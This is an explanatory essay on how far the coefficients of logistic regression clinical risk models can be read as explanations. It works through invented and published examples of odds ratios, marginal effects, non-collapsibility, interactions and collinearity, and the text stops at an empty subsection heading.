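# Reading logistic regression coefficients as explanations in clinical risk models

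## How a logistic risk model works and why its coefficients are offered as explanations

A clinical risk model is a formula that uses facts about a patient to estimate their chance of a particular event, such as death in hospital, a stroke or an emergency admission within the year. Doctors use the estimate to decide whom to watch closely and whom to treat, and to tell patients what to expect. In *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts*, a primer for kidney specialists, Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2025) ask developers of any such model to specify in advance when the prediction starts, which population it is for and what purpose it serves.

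Many clinical risk models are logistic regressions. A logistic regression assigns one number, called a coefficient, to each input, and the whole model fits in a short table. Readers may therefore treat the table as a list of reasons and say, for example, that a patient is at high risk because of her age and heart failure. Whether the table supports that explanation depends on how we interpret the coefficients, which requires knowing how the formula uses them.

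### From a patient to a probability

Suppose a general practice wants to know the risk that a patient aged 65 or over will have an emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months. In this invented example, the practice's model has three predictors, or inputs: the patient's age, the number of medicines they take regularly, and whether they have heart failure.

The model cannot simply add up contributions and treat the total as a probability, because the total could fall below 0 or rise above 1. Logistic regression does its adding on another scale. If the risk is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so that a risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They can take any value, with 0 standing for a risk of 50% and negative numbers for anything lower. The general formula with three predictors is

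log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here the x's are the patient's values. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the numbers that multiply those values before the terms go into the sum. The remaining number, b₀, is the intercept: the log-odds of a patient whose predictors all equal zero. In the invented model,

log-odds = −3.0 + 0.04 × (years over 65) + 0.10 × (regular medicines) + 0.80 × (heart failure, 1 for yes and 0 for no)

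For a woman of 80 who has heart failure and takes eight medicines, the sum runs as follows.

| Term | Coefficient | Her value | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −3.0 |
| Years over 65 | 0.04 | 15 | +0.6 |
| Regular medicines | 0.10 | 8 | +0.8 |
| Heart failure | 0.80 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Total | | | −0.8 |

Log-odds convert to a probability by the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). Her log-odds are −0.8, so her risk is 1/(1 + e^0.8), or 31%. For a patient aged exactly 65 with no medicines and no heart failure, the log-odds equal the intercept, which gives a risk of about 5%.

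Medical papers often report odds ratios instead of coefficients. An odds ratio is the exponential of a coefficient, the factor by which the odds change for one more unit of the predictor. The odds ratio for heart failure in this model is e^0.8, about 2.2. The woman's odds are 0.45, and they would be 0.20 if the heart-failure term were zero. The odds ratio for one more medicine is e^0.1, about 1.11.

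Researchers estimate a real model's coefficients from the records of past patients. The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the intercept and coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. It multiplies together the model's p for each patient who had the event and 1 − p for each patient who did not, and chooses the values that make this product as large as possible. This criterion applies to the predictions taken together, and no step checks what any single coefficient stands for.

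A coefficient's standard error is the typical amount it would vary from one sample of patients to another. Kurakawa, Okada and colleagues (2025), in *Children Comorbidity Score, a Simple Predictor for In-hospital Mortality*, used records of nearly two million Japanese inpatients aged 3 to 17 to predict death in hospital. Their coefficient for neurological conditions is 1.954, with a 95% confidence interval that implies a standard error of about 0.04. The coefficient for premature and neonatal disorders is 1.168, and its implied standard error is larger, at about 0.26, because only 645 of the children had such a diagnosis.

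### Fewer predictors and rounder numbers

A hospital database may offer hundreds of candidate predictors. A sparse model keeps only a few of them and gives all the others a coefficient of zero. Researchers often obtain one with the lasso, a fitting method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets some of them to zero. The model in *Sina Score as a New Machine Learning-Derived Online Prediction Model of Mortality*, for patients with cirrhosis who are waiting for a liver transplant, kept five:

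log-odds of death = 19.8846 − 0.0956 × hand-grip strength (kg) + 0.0351 × skeletal muscle index − 0.0308 × arterial pressure (mmHg) − 0.1324 × sodium (mEq/L) − 0.0520 × total bilirubin (mg/dL)

A reader can reproduce a prediction from this formula with a calculator. Anyone who knows liver disease will notice that the last term lowers the predicted risk of death as bilirubin rises, even though bilirubin builds up in the blood as the liver fails.

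Calculating with even five decimal numbers is impractical on a ward round, so developers often turn the coefficients into points. They decide how much log-odds one point is worth, divide each coefficient by that amount and round. *Pre-Interventional Risk Assessment in The Elderly* does this for a score with three yes/no predictors, setting one point equal to the coefficient of one of them. Its underlying model is a Cox regression, which is related to the logistic model but models the time until an event. In the invented admission model, let one point be worth 0.4. Heart failure then adds two points, every full ten years over 65 adds one, and every four medicines add one. The woman of 80 scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Five points correspond to log-odds of −3.0 + 5 × 0.4 = −1.0 and a risk of 27%, compared with 31% from the unrounded formula.

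Kurakawa and colleagues multiplied their coefficients by four and rounded the results to whole points. Cancer went from 2.407 to 10 points, neurological conditions from 1.954 to 8 and gastrointestinal conditions from 0.237 to 1. Metabolic conditions, at 0.091, rounded to zero and dropped out of the score. The 4C Mortality Score, for adults in hospital with covid-19, is a better-known product of the same approach. In *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) scaled the lasso coefficients of eight predictors to give a total between 0 and 21. Among the patients they tested the score on, 62% of those with 15 points or more died, compared with 1% of those with 3 or fewer.

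Rounding can distort a prediction more than it did for the woman of 80. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model with two coefficients of 5.3 and 6.1 and many others of 0.31 or less. Rounding to whole numbers turns all the small coefficients into zero, though together they may account for a good part of the prediction. Rudin, Chen and colleagues prefer to use software that searches directly for the best whole-number coefficients. One such program, RiskSLIM, produced 2HELPS2B, a score that intensive care units use to estimate seizure risk from brain-wave recordings. According to *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*, totals of 0 to 5 correspond to risks of 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The logistic formula gives very nearly the same risks when the log-odds equal the score minus 3, so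 each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Not every score takes its points from coefficient values, however. In *MISS*, Grzeszczyk, Trzciński and Sitek (2024) describe scores whose makers kept only the sign of each coefficient and gave every predictor plus or minus one point. They also list CHADS₂, a widely used stroke score, among the scores that people built by hand from scarce data.

### Three readings of the same coefficient

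Return to the coefficient of 0.10 for medicines. People say at least three different things on the strength of a number like this.

- On the *model reading*, the formula adds 0.10 to a patient's log-odds for each regular medicine on the list.
- On the *associational reading*, patients who take one more medicine than others of the same age and heart-failure status have log-odds of admission that are higher by 0.10.
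- On the *causal reading*, taking one medicine away from a patient would lower that patient's log-odds of admission by 0.10.

The model reading is arithmetic, so the formula is enough to check it. The associational reading is a claim about a population, so it can be wrong if the sample was small or unrepresentative, or if the true relation is not a straight line on the log-odds scale. The causal reading is about an intervention that may not appear in the data, and it can be wrong even when the other two are right. Patients on many medicines tend to be sicker in ways that age and heart failure do not capture, and stopping a heart drug the woman needs may well put her in hospital.

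Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023), in *On the uses and abuses of regression models*, sort research questions into descriptive, predictive and causal ones. They define the coefficient in a simple linear regression as the difference in average outcome between individuals whose values of a variable differ by one unit, and they object to the common suggestion that changing the variable by one unit would change the outcome by the same amount. *Regression and Causality* (2020) is stricter about prediction. It treats the coefficients as part of a function from inputs to an output, with no guarantee that they have any explanatory meaning outside a causal framework. A causal framework is a set of assumptions about what affects what, which researchers often draw as a causal diagram with an arrow for each assumed direct effect.

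The published children's score shows how much the readings of a coefficient can differ. Its coefficient for respiratory disease is −0.628, so the score subtracts three points when a child has a respiratory condition on record. These children did die less often than others (the condition appeared in the records of 4.7% of those who died and 7.4% of those who survived), but few people would conclude that lung disease protects children. Kurakawa and colleagues instead suggest a coding bias, in which hospitals are less likely to record a minor condition when a child is gravely ill, so the children with the code are relatively healthy.

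### The argument for transparent models

The most influential case for offering coefficients as explanations comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, first author of the 2021 survey, who was criticizing a different practice. Developers often fit a "black box", a model too complicated for anyone to follow, and then build a second, simpler model to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that the second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, the original would be superfluous. If it matches in 90% of cases, she argues, it misdescribes the original in the other 10%, so the user cannot trust the explanation or the model behind it.

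A model that matches another's predictions does not necessarily explain them, because the two models can use different variables to reach the same answer. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the approximation could depend on race even if COMPAS did not use it beyond those correlations.

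When people can read a model directly, its calculation is the explanation and is therefore, in Rudin's phrase, "faithful to what the model actually computes". Rudin and colleagues add that a sparse linear model does not need SHAP, a popular technique for dividing a prediction among its inputs, because the formula already shows which predictors enter and how. They say transparency lets users decide whether to trust a model, but they do not promise that doctors will trust it.

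Much of the appeal of a visible formula is practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin notes that if 1% of them were mistyped, more than half of all completed forms would contain an error. Someone who can see the formula can also see what it leaves out and allow for that. Rudin also holds that with structured data and meaningful predictors, complex models are often no more accurate than logistic regression once the data are properly prepared.

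Medical researchers have also adopted this argument. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, want interpretability built in from the start, and praise lasso models for giving experts a short linear score they can follow. Papers from 2026 mostly present the idea as common knowledge. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) credits logistic regression with "straightforward coefficient interpretation", and *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) says sparse regressions show each variable's contribution through its coefficient. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends classical interpretable models as the primary choice in high-stakes clinical settings, but warns that they can mislead when their assumptions fail.

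Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of this claim in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*. They write that their model's non-zero coefficients "provide a transparent explanation for any individual risk score". The model, much like the invented one, is a lasso logistic regression. They fitted it to the primary care records of 570,125 English patients aged 65 and over to predict emergency admission within twelve months. They then tested how well it ranked patients who went into hospital above those who did not, using 63,347 further patients. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.733, compared with 0.710 for a random forest and 0.702 for a neural network. This fits Rudin's view of accuracy.

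Aslam and colleagues' model has 548 coefficients. Rudin wanted sparse models because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Part of that concern is met because most of the model's predictors are yes/no indicators, which add nothing for a patient who lacks the condition or the medicine, so the sum for one person may be fairly short. It is harder to argue that a person can grasp the whole model. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test that requires an account of every part of a model and of how the parts combine, in terms its audience can understand. A regression with five predictors passes, because "these five factors add up" is a usable account. One with 10,000 most likely fails, unless its predictors fall into meaningful groups. They apply the test to PREDICT, a heart-risk model used in about a third of New Zealand's primary care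 practices, and sort its 12 predictors into four such groups. For a model with 548 coefficients, the developers would be responsible for finding the groups.

Where the argument succeeds, it supports reading coefficients as explanations of the model. Rudin states that "explanation" in this debate refers to how the model works, not how the world works. Merry and colleagues write that "a model can be inherently explainable but wrong." The cirrhosis formula shows exactly how bilirubin enters the prediction, but this does not explain the minus sign. Janse and colleagues likewise accept that coefficients indicate how much each predictor contributes to a prediction, but reject treating them as causal effects.

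In practice, descriptions of these models drift from association towards causation. Rudin and colleagues recommend point scores for questions such as what could keep a patient's score low, and they print a screening score for sleep apnoea that gives 2 points for a body mass index of 30 or more and another 2 for 40 or more. A man of 50 with an index of 41 and normal blood pressure scores 4 and screens positive; at an index of 29 he would score 0 and screen negative. The points show how his score would change, but not whether losing the weight would cure his apnoea. Aslam and colleagues move from a transparent formula to conditions and medicines "most strongly associated with hospitalisation risk", which is the associational reading, and then to "actionable insight" for clinical audit. They intend the model to help choose patients for medication reviews, where a clinician decides which drugs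 to stop. In that setting, readers are especially likely to take a drug's positive coefficient as evidence that the drug causes hospitalisation, but the case for transparency does not justify that reading.

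## What the sign and size of a coefficient say about risk

A reader can misinterpret a coefficient even on the model reading, which covers only what the formula does with a patient's values. The sign is easier to interpret than the size. The predicted probability rises whenever the log-odds rise, so with the other predictors fixed, a higher value of a predictor raises the predicted risk if its coefficient is positive and lowers it if the coefficient is negative. This holds for every patient, provided the predictor enters the formula only once.

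The sign of a coefficient depends on whether the developers chose to count a rise or a fall in the variable. The PREVENT equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, include eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood. High values are good, yet the coefficient for eGFR below 60 is +0.60 for women in the table on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators. It is positive because the formula divides eGFR by −15, as the table's next column shows, so 0.60 is the coefficient for a 15-unit fall.

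### Units and spread

The size of a coefficient depends on the unit of its predictor. For example, some laboratories report creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and others in micromoles per litre (µmol/L). One mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L, so a model with a creatinine coefficient of 0.4 per mg/dL has a coefficient of 0.4/88.4, or about 0.0045, per µmol/L. For a patient with a creatinine of 2 mg/dL, or 176.8 µmol/L, either version adds 0.8 to the log-odds. But the odds ratio is 1.49 per mg/dL and 1.005 per µmol/L, and a reader could easily dismiss the second as negligible.

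One way to avoid this problem is to ask how much of one predictor changes the log-odds as much as a given amount of another. In the invented admission model from the previous section, heart failure adds 0.80 to the log-odds, as much as 20 years of age or eight regular medicines. Measuring age in months instead of years would not change this comparison.

A more common remedy is the standardised coefficient, the coefficient multiplied by the predictor's standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of patients' values from the average). It gives the change in log-odds for a typical difference between patients instead of for one unit. In linear regression, analysts often also divide by the outcome's standard deviation, but this section omits that step. The table applies the admission model, unchanged, to two invented groups, a general practice and a heart clinic. Heart failure affects 10%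 of patients in the practice and half of those in the clinic, where the number of medicines also varies less because nearly everyone takes several.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard deviation, practice | Standardised, practice | Standard deviation, clinic | Standardised, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Regular medicines | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.30 |
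| Years over 65 | 0.04 | 7 | 0.28 | 7 | 0.28 |

Heart failure has the largest raw coefficient, but its standardised coefficient is the smallest in the practice and the largest in the clinic, even though the formula is the same in both.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has objected to standardised coefficients for decades, beginning with *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986). His main objection is that a standardised coefficient mixes the relation between predictor and outcome with the predictor's spread in one particular sample, and that spread may be an accident of study design. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* (2023) recounts an example that Greenland and others gave in 1991. Two studies used logistic regression to relate cholesterol to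 coronary heart disease. The Pooling Project analysis took people aged 40 to 59, while most of the men in the Honolulu Heart Study were 60 to 75. Cholesterol varies with age, so its standard deviation probably differed between the two samples, and standardising would have made two comparable coefficients less comparable.

The same article simulates this problem with linear regression. A predictor has a true coefficient of 1 in one population and 2 in another, but its standard deviation is 9 in the first and 4 in the second. Multiplying the coefficient by the standard deviation gives 9 and 8, so the population with the weaker relation appears to have the stronger one. A larger sample does not help, because it only makes the estimates of 9 and 8 more precise.

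Standardising a yes/no predictor also produces a unit that no patient can have. One standard deviation of heart failure in the general practice is 0.3 of a diagnosis. *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* (2025) reviews this criticism among others. Standardising is harmless as a change of units where readers think in standard deviations, as the Virginia article accepts. It causes problems when someone treats the results as a common scale for comparison.

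### From odds to risk

Odds ratios also depend on the predictor's unit, since they are exponentials of coefficients. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds double, though many people read it as "twice as likely". How much the risk changes depends on the starting risk. The last column below gives the risk ratio, which is the second risk divided by the first.

| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after doubling | Risk after | Risk ratio |
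|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.041 | 3.9% | 1.96 |
| 40% | 0.667 | 1.333 | 57.1% | 1.43 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 88.9% | 1.11 |

Reading an odds ratio of 2 as "twice as likely" is nearly right when the starting risk is 2%, but impossible when it is 80%, because the doubled risk would exceed 100%. Voas and Watt (2024), in *The odds are it's wrong*, say that odds ratios approximate relative risks only up to a probability of about 10%, above which the two diverge quickly. In one of their examples, 98% of women and 92% of men pass a course. The odds ratio is 4.26, though women are only about 1.07 times as likely to pass. They found the error even in a textbook that warned against it. The second edition of *Statistics at Square Two* contrasted odds ratios with relative risks, then used an odds ratio of 2.24 to describe an older person as 2.24 times more likely to have hypertension. Pananos (2024),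 in *You Just Said Something Wrong About Logistic Regression*, is less strict and accepts the approximation if the odds ratio or the starting risk is small enough. It is often adequate for a model of a rare event in a healthy population, but not for hospital patients with covid-19, since more than half of those with high 4C scores died.

An alternative is to describe the change in probability directly. Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, recommend marginal effects for this purpose. For a continuous predictor, the marginal effect is the slope of the risk curve at a given patient's position:

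marginal effect = b × p × (1 − p)

The slope of predicted risk against a predictor is b × p(1 − p), where b is the coefficient and p is the patient's predicted risk. The product p(1 − p) is largest at a risk of 50%, where it equals one quarter, so the steepest possible slope is b/4. In the admission model, the coefficient for medicines is 0.10. For the 80-year-old woman with a risk of 31%, predicted risk rises at a rate of 0.10 × 0.31 × 0.69, or about 2.1 percentage points per medicine. For the 65-year-old patient with a risk of about 5%, the rate is under half a point per medicine.

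For a yes/no predictor, the calculation subtracts one predicted risk from another. The woman's risk is 31% with heart failure and would be 17% if the heart-failure term were zero, a difference of 14 percentage points. For a person of 65 on no medicines, the same coefficient of 0.80 raises the risk from 5% to 10%.

The change in predicted probability varies from patient to patient, so researchers usually calculate it for everyone in the sample and take the mean, called the average marginal effect. Norton and Dowd use survey data on 16,278 American adults under 65 to fit a logistic model that predicts whether a person takes any prescription drug. The coefficient for age is 0.0388 and the odds ratio is 1.04. The average marginal effect is 0.0078, so the predicted probability rises by about 0.8 percentage points per year of age. That figure is much easier to picture, but it leaves out how much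 the yearly increase varies, which is up to threefold across ages among men and women with and without insurance.

Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2019), in *Marginal Effects*, describe two other ways to report a marginal effect. Researchers can calculate it for a person with average values of every variable, who may be 20% diabetic, or for a specific kind of patient, which is surely the most useful way to explain one person's risk. They also advise giving the starting risk, because a change of one percentage point matters much more when the starting risk is 2% than when it is 80%. In case-control studies, researchers choose how many patients with the disease to include, so the share of cases in the sample differs from the share in the population. A simple logistic model therefore cannot give meaningful marginal effects in these studies, and odds ratios remain the right measure.

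A marginal effect is a change in the formula's output. Expressing it on the probability scale does not make it causal, although the word "effect" suggests causation.

### Odds ratios that change without confounding

An odds ratio can change when another cause of the outcome is added to the model, even if that cause is unrelated to the predictor. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. In an invented group of hip-fracture patients, half are frail. The outcome is needing home care after discharge, and the predictor is delirium, a state of acute confusion. Without delirium, 20% of the non-frail patients and 80% of the frail ones need care. Delirium multiplies the odds of needing care by 4 in both groups.

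| Patients | Risk without delirium | Risk with delirium | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not frail | 20% | 50% | 4 |
| Frail | 80% | 94.1% | 4 |
| Everyone | 50% | 72.1% | 2.58 |

The odds with delirium are 1 rather than 0.25 in the first row, and 16 rather than 4 in the second, where odds of 16 are a risk of 16/17. If delirium is equally common in frail and non-frail patients, the risks for everyone are simple averages of the two rows: 50% without delirium (odds of 1) and 72.1% with it (odds of 2.58). A logistic model with delirium and frailty as predictors gives delirium a coefficient of 1.39, the logarithm of 4. If the model leaves out frailty, the coefficient for delirium is 0.95, the logarithm of 2.58.

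The odds ratio of 4 is conditional, because it compares patients who match on frailty. The odds ratio of 2.58 is marginal, a term that here refers to the totals in the margin of a table and is unrelated to marginal effects. Confounding cannot explain the difference between them, because it arises when something that affects the outcome is unevenly distributed between the groups being compared, and frailty is equally common in patients with and without delirium.

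The gap comes from the shape of the risk curve. Delirium adds 30 points to the risk of non-frail patients but only 14.1 points to that of frail patients, whose risk is already high and has less room to rise. The average of the two is 22.1 points, which matches the difference in the bottom row. But risk in that row starts at 50%, where the curve is steepest, so a step of only 0.95 in the log-odds raises it by 22.1 points. Odds ratios therefore don't average across groups the way risk differences do.

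Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, give a similar table with a conditional odds ratio of 2.67 and a marginal one of 2.25. They point out that many statisticians had called any such difference "confounding", and argue that neither figure is biased as long as nobody mistakes one for the other. The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) takes the same position. In its hypothetical trial, a new drug has an odds ratio of 8.0 both among patients with a certain biomarker and among those without it, but 4.8 among all patients together. Neither randomisation nor a larger trial removes the difference, so the FDA asks companies to specify in advance whether they want to estimate the conditional or the marginal odds ratio.

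*Rothman diagrams* (2025) shows geometrically that the marginal odds ratio lies closer to 1 than the conditional odds ratio shared by all strata, and that the gap is small unless the added variable is a strong risk factor and the odds ratio is far from 1. The gap is also small when the outcome is rare. If the baseline risks in the delirium example were 1% and 4% instead of 20% and 80%, the marginal odds ratio would be 3.9. The problem therefore mainly affects models of common outcomes with strong predictors, which include many hospital models.

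### Comparing coefficients between models

Researchers often fit a model with one predictor of interest and then add others. They suspect confounding if the first coefficient changes and call the result robust if it doesn't. Norton and Dowd reject this procedure for logistic models.

The coefficients in a logistic model can grow when a predictor is added. One explanation assumes that a hidden continuous quantity, such as how ill a patient is, produces the event once it passes a threshold. The data show only whether the event happened, so the hidden quantity has no natural unit. The model in effect expresses its coefficients in units of the variation that its predictors leave unexplained. When a new predictor explains some of that variation, the unit shrinks and the other coefficients grow.

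Norton and Dowd simulated 10,000 observations with five mutually independent predictors, then fitted the model with three of them and with all five. With all five, the odds ratio of one predictor rose from 2.7 to 38.7, while its average marginal effect barely changed, from 19.7 to 20.3 percentage points. This is an extreme case because the two added predictors were very strong, but it shows that a coefficient can change a lot without any confounding.

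Adjustment can also leave an odds ratio unchanged when there is confounding, so someone who only checks for a change would miss it. Greenland, Robins and Pearl altered their example so that the groups under comparison differed in a risk factor, which created confounding. The unadjusted odds ratio rose to 2.67, the same as the conditional one.

Comparisons between populations have the same problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that in meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, the conditional odds ratio in a mixed population generally differs from the one that its more uniform subpopulations share. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) shows a similar effect within a single study. Its simulation holds the regression coefficients constant over time, but the patients who remain eligible become more alike, so the marginal odds ratio moves towards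 the conditional value of about 2.7. A pooled estimate of 2.53 then describes no identifiable group of patients. In a review the paper cites, 30 of 38 published studies reported odds ratios or hazard ratios, and hazard ratios have the same problem.

Norton and Dowd conclude that nobody should compare odds ratios across samples or across models with different predictors. This seems too strict as a blanket rule, since the distortion may be smaller than the standard error when the outcome is rare and the coefficients are modest. But age can have different coefficients in a sparse model and a large one fitted to the same patients, even if age is unrelated to all the predictors found only in the large model. In that case, neither coefficient is wrong. The lasso penalty adds a further difference by shrinking coefficients towards zero.

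### Several coefficients for one predictor

So far each predictor has had one coefficient. Many clinical models are less simple. An interaction term multiplies two predictors together, so that the coefficient of one depends on the value of the other. The PREVENT equations for women contain these three terms for cholesterol and statins, the drugs that lower it:

0.0305 × c − 0.1478 × s + 0.1198 × c × s

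Here s is 1 for a woman who takes a statin and 0 otherwise, and c is her non-HDL cholesterol (total cholesterol minus the "good" kind) in mmol/L, minus 3.5. The coefficient of −0.1478 is the difference between statin users and non-users only when c is zero, at a cholesterol of exactly 3.5. At 5.5, c equals 2 and the difference is −0.1478 + 2 × 0.1198, or +0.09. So among women with high cholesterol, the formula gives statin users a slightly higher risk than non-users with the same cholesterol. Both signs are correct for the patients they describe, but a reader who saw only the main coefficient would wrongly conclude that the formula gives statin users a lower risk at every cholesterol level.

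The interaction coefficient is also hard to interpret alone. Its exponential, about 1.13, is the ratio of two odds ratios. *Modelling higher education dropouts using sparse and interpretable post-clustering logistic regression* (2025), which uses many such terms, warns that the interaction coefficient is not the logarithm of an adjusted odds ratio and that the main coefficients lose their usual interpretation too. On the probability scale, a predictor's effect depends on the values of the others even without a product term. In the admission model, which has no interactions, heart failure added 14 percentage points to the 80-year-old woman's risk and 5 to the 65-year-old's.

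Curved relations cause a similar problem, because a model can give one predictor more than one coefficient. PREVENT splits systolic blood pressure at 110 mmHg. For a 55-year-old woman who takes no blood-pressure drugs, the coefficient per 20 mmHg is −0.24 below 110 and +0.36 above it, so her predicted risk falls as her pressure rises to 110 and then increases. PREVENT also splits eGFR at 60. A fall of 15 units adds 0.60 to the log-odds below 60 but only 0.04 above it.

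Developers who fit a straight line to a curved relationship get a single coefficient, but it may be more misleading than two. Janse and colleagues use the example of body mass index, where both low and high values tend to go with poor outcomes. A straight line through this U shape can be almost flat, and its near-zero coefficient would suggest that body mass index is irrelevant. Their remedy is a spline, which divides the predictor's range into pieces, gives each piece its own coefficients and joins the pieces smoothly. Those coefficients can be interpreted only together, preferably using a graph of predicted risk against the predictor.

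A reader can also learn almost nothing about a curved relation from its average slope, even when the average is arithmetically correct. The University of Virginia Library's *A Beginner's Guide to Marginal Effects* gives the example of a curve whose slope is 7.2 at one data point and 2.4 at another, but averages −0.47 over all 20 points.

### Whether to rank predictors

Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, say that in general readers of a coefficient table should not try to rank the predictors by importance, because the size and sign of each coefficient depend on all the other predictors in the model. Those depend in turn on which candidate predictors the developers started with and how they coded them. A group of predictors may forecast an outcome accurately without any one of them having a sensible interpretation by itself. Arnold and colleagues concede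 that ranking could be useful in a small number of cases, but do not say which.

Janse and colleagues are more permissive and accept coefficients as a guide to each predictor's contribution. They add that the reader should consider the range of values each predictor can have.

In the admission model, if patients take between 0 and 20 medicines, the medicines term can vary by 2.0 on the log-odds scale. The age term can vary by 1.4 between ages 65 and 100, and the heart failure term by 0.8, so medicines rank first. But a single patient on 20 medicines may have set that range. If the maximum were 12, the medicines term would vary by 1.2 and rank below age.

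Explaining one person's risk also requires choosing a patient to compare her with. If the woman of 80 is compared with someone of 65 who takes no medicines and doesn't have heart failure, age contributes 0.6, medicines 0.8 and heart failure 0.8. A doctor might prefer to compare her with the practice's average patient. If that patient is 75 and takes five medicines, and heart failure is set to 0.1 because 10% of patients have it, the contributions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.72, and heart failure accounts for more than half of the total. Her predicted risk is 31% in both cases.

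The permissive view is therefore right that a ranking can fairly describe how one formula spreads out predictions in one population, if its makers state the range and comparison they used. But the ranking doesn't support the inference many readers want to draw next, that the predictor that moves the prediction most also matters most in the disease. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a model of blood clots in cancer patients that uses D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only after clotting has begun. D-dimer could top any ranking of predictors in such a model, even though it is a marker of clots and doesn't cause them.

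Because of non-collapsibility, adding a predictor that is unrelated to the others pushes their coefficients further from zero, but it cannot reverse their signs. A coefficient can change sign only if the new predictor is correlated with the existing one.

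## How correlated predictors blur coefficients

Most clinical predictors are correlated. Older patients take more medicines, for example, and a patient with one raised marker of inflammation usually has others. When the correlation is strong enough to make separate coefficients hard to estimate, statisticians call it collinearity. A collinear predictor's coefficient can have the wrong sign by chance, which a larger sample will usually correct. But correlation can also mean that the coefficient that gives the best predictions has a sign that looks wrong, and more data won't change that.

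### Why the standard errors grow

In logistic regression, standard errors come from the information matrix, X′WX. X is the data table, with a row for each patient and a column for each predictor. W contains a weight for each patient, p(1 − p), where p is the patient's predicted risk. Inverting the matrix gives the variances of the coefficients, and the square roots of these variances are the standard errors.

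Suppose a model has two predictors, both blood markers of inflammation, each standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is r, and for now all n patients have the same weight w. The intercept drops out of the calculation because both markers average zero. With a semicolon separating the rows, the matrix for the two coefficients is

X′WX = nw × [1, r; r, 1]

and its inverse is

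(X′WX)⁻¹ = 1/(nw(1 − r²)) × [1, −r; −r, 1]

The diagonal entries are the variances of the coefficients, each equal to 1/(nw(1 − r²)). Without the correlation, each would be 1/(nw). The ratio of the two, 1/(1 − r²), is the variance inflation factor (VIF). It equals 5.3 at r = 0.9 and 10.3 at r = 0.95. The standard error grows by the square root of the VIF, so at r = 0.95 it is 3.2 times as large as with uncorrelated markers.

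The −r off the diagonal means that the errors in the two coefficients are negatively correlated. If one estimate is too high, the other is probably too low, and the errors largely cancel in the sum. To see this, rewrite the two terms of the model as

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ = (b₁ + b₂) × (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (b₁ − b₂) × (x₁ − x₂)/2

The average of the markers, (x₁ + x₂)/2, is uncorrelated with half their difference, (x₁ − x₂)/2, so the data provide separate information about each. Their variances are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2, respectively. The variance of the sum of the coefficients is therefore 2/(nw(1 + r)), and that of their difference is 2/(nw(1 − r)). The last two columns of the table below give these variances as multiples of 1/(nw).

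| Correlation | VIF | Standard error multiplied by | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 1.03 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 | 1.01 | 200 |

When two markers are strongly correlated, many patients have both high or both low. Comparing these two groups shows what the markers predict together. Only patients with one marker high and the other low can show which marker matters, and there are few of them.

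With more than two predictors, each has its own VIF, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that predictor's variance that a linear regression on the other predictors explains. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula from the inverse of the correlation matrix. It has this form because only the part of a predictor that the others cannot reproduce, which is 1 − R² of its variance, helps to estimate its coefficient. This problem may not show in a table of pairwise correlations. For example, if a symptom score is the sum of five independent items with equal variances, its correlation with each item is only 0.45, but the five together determine it completely. A model that included the score and all five items would have no unique coefficients.

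### What the weights change

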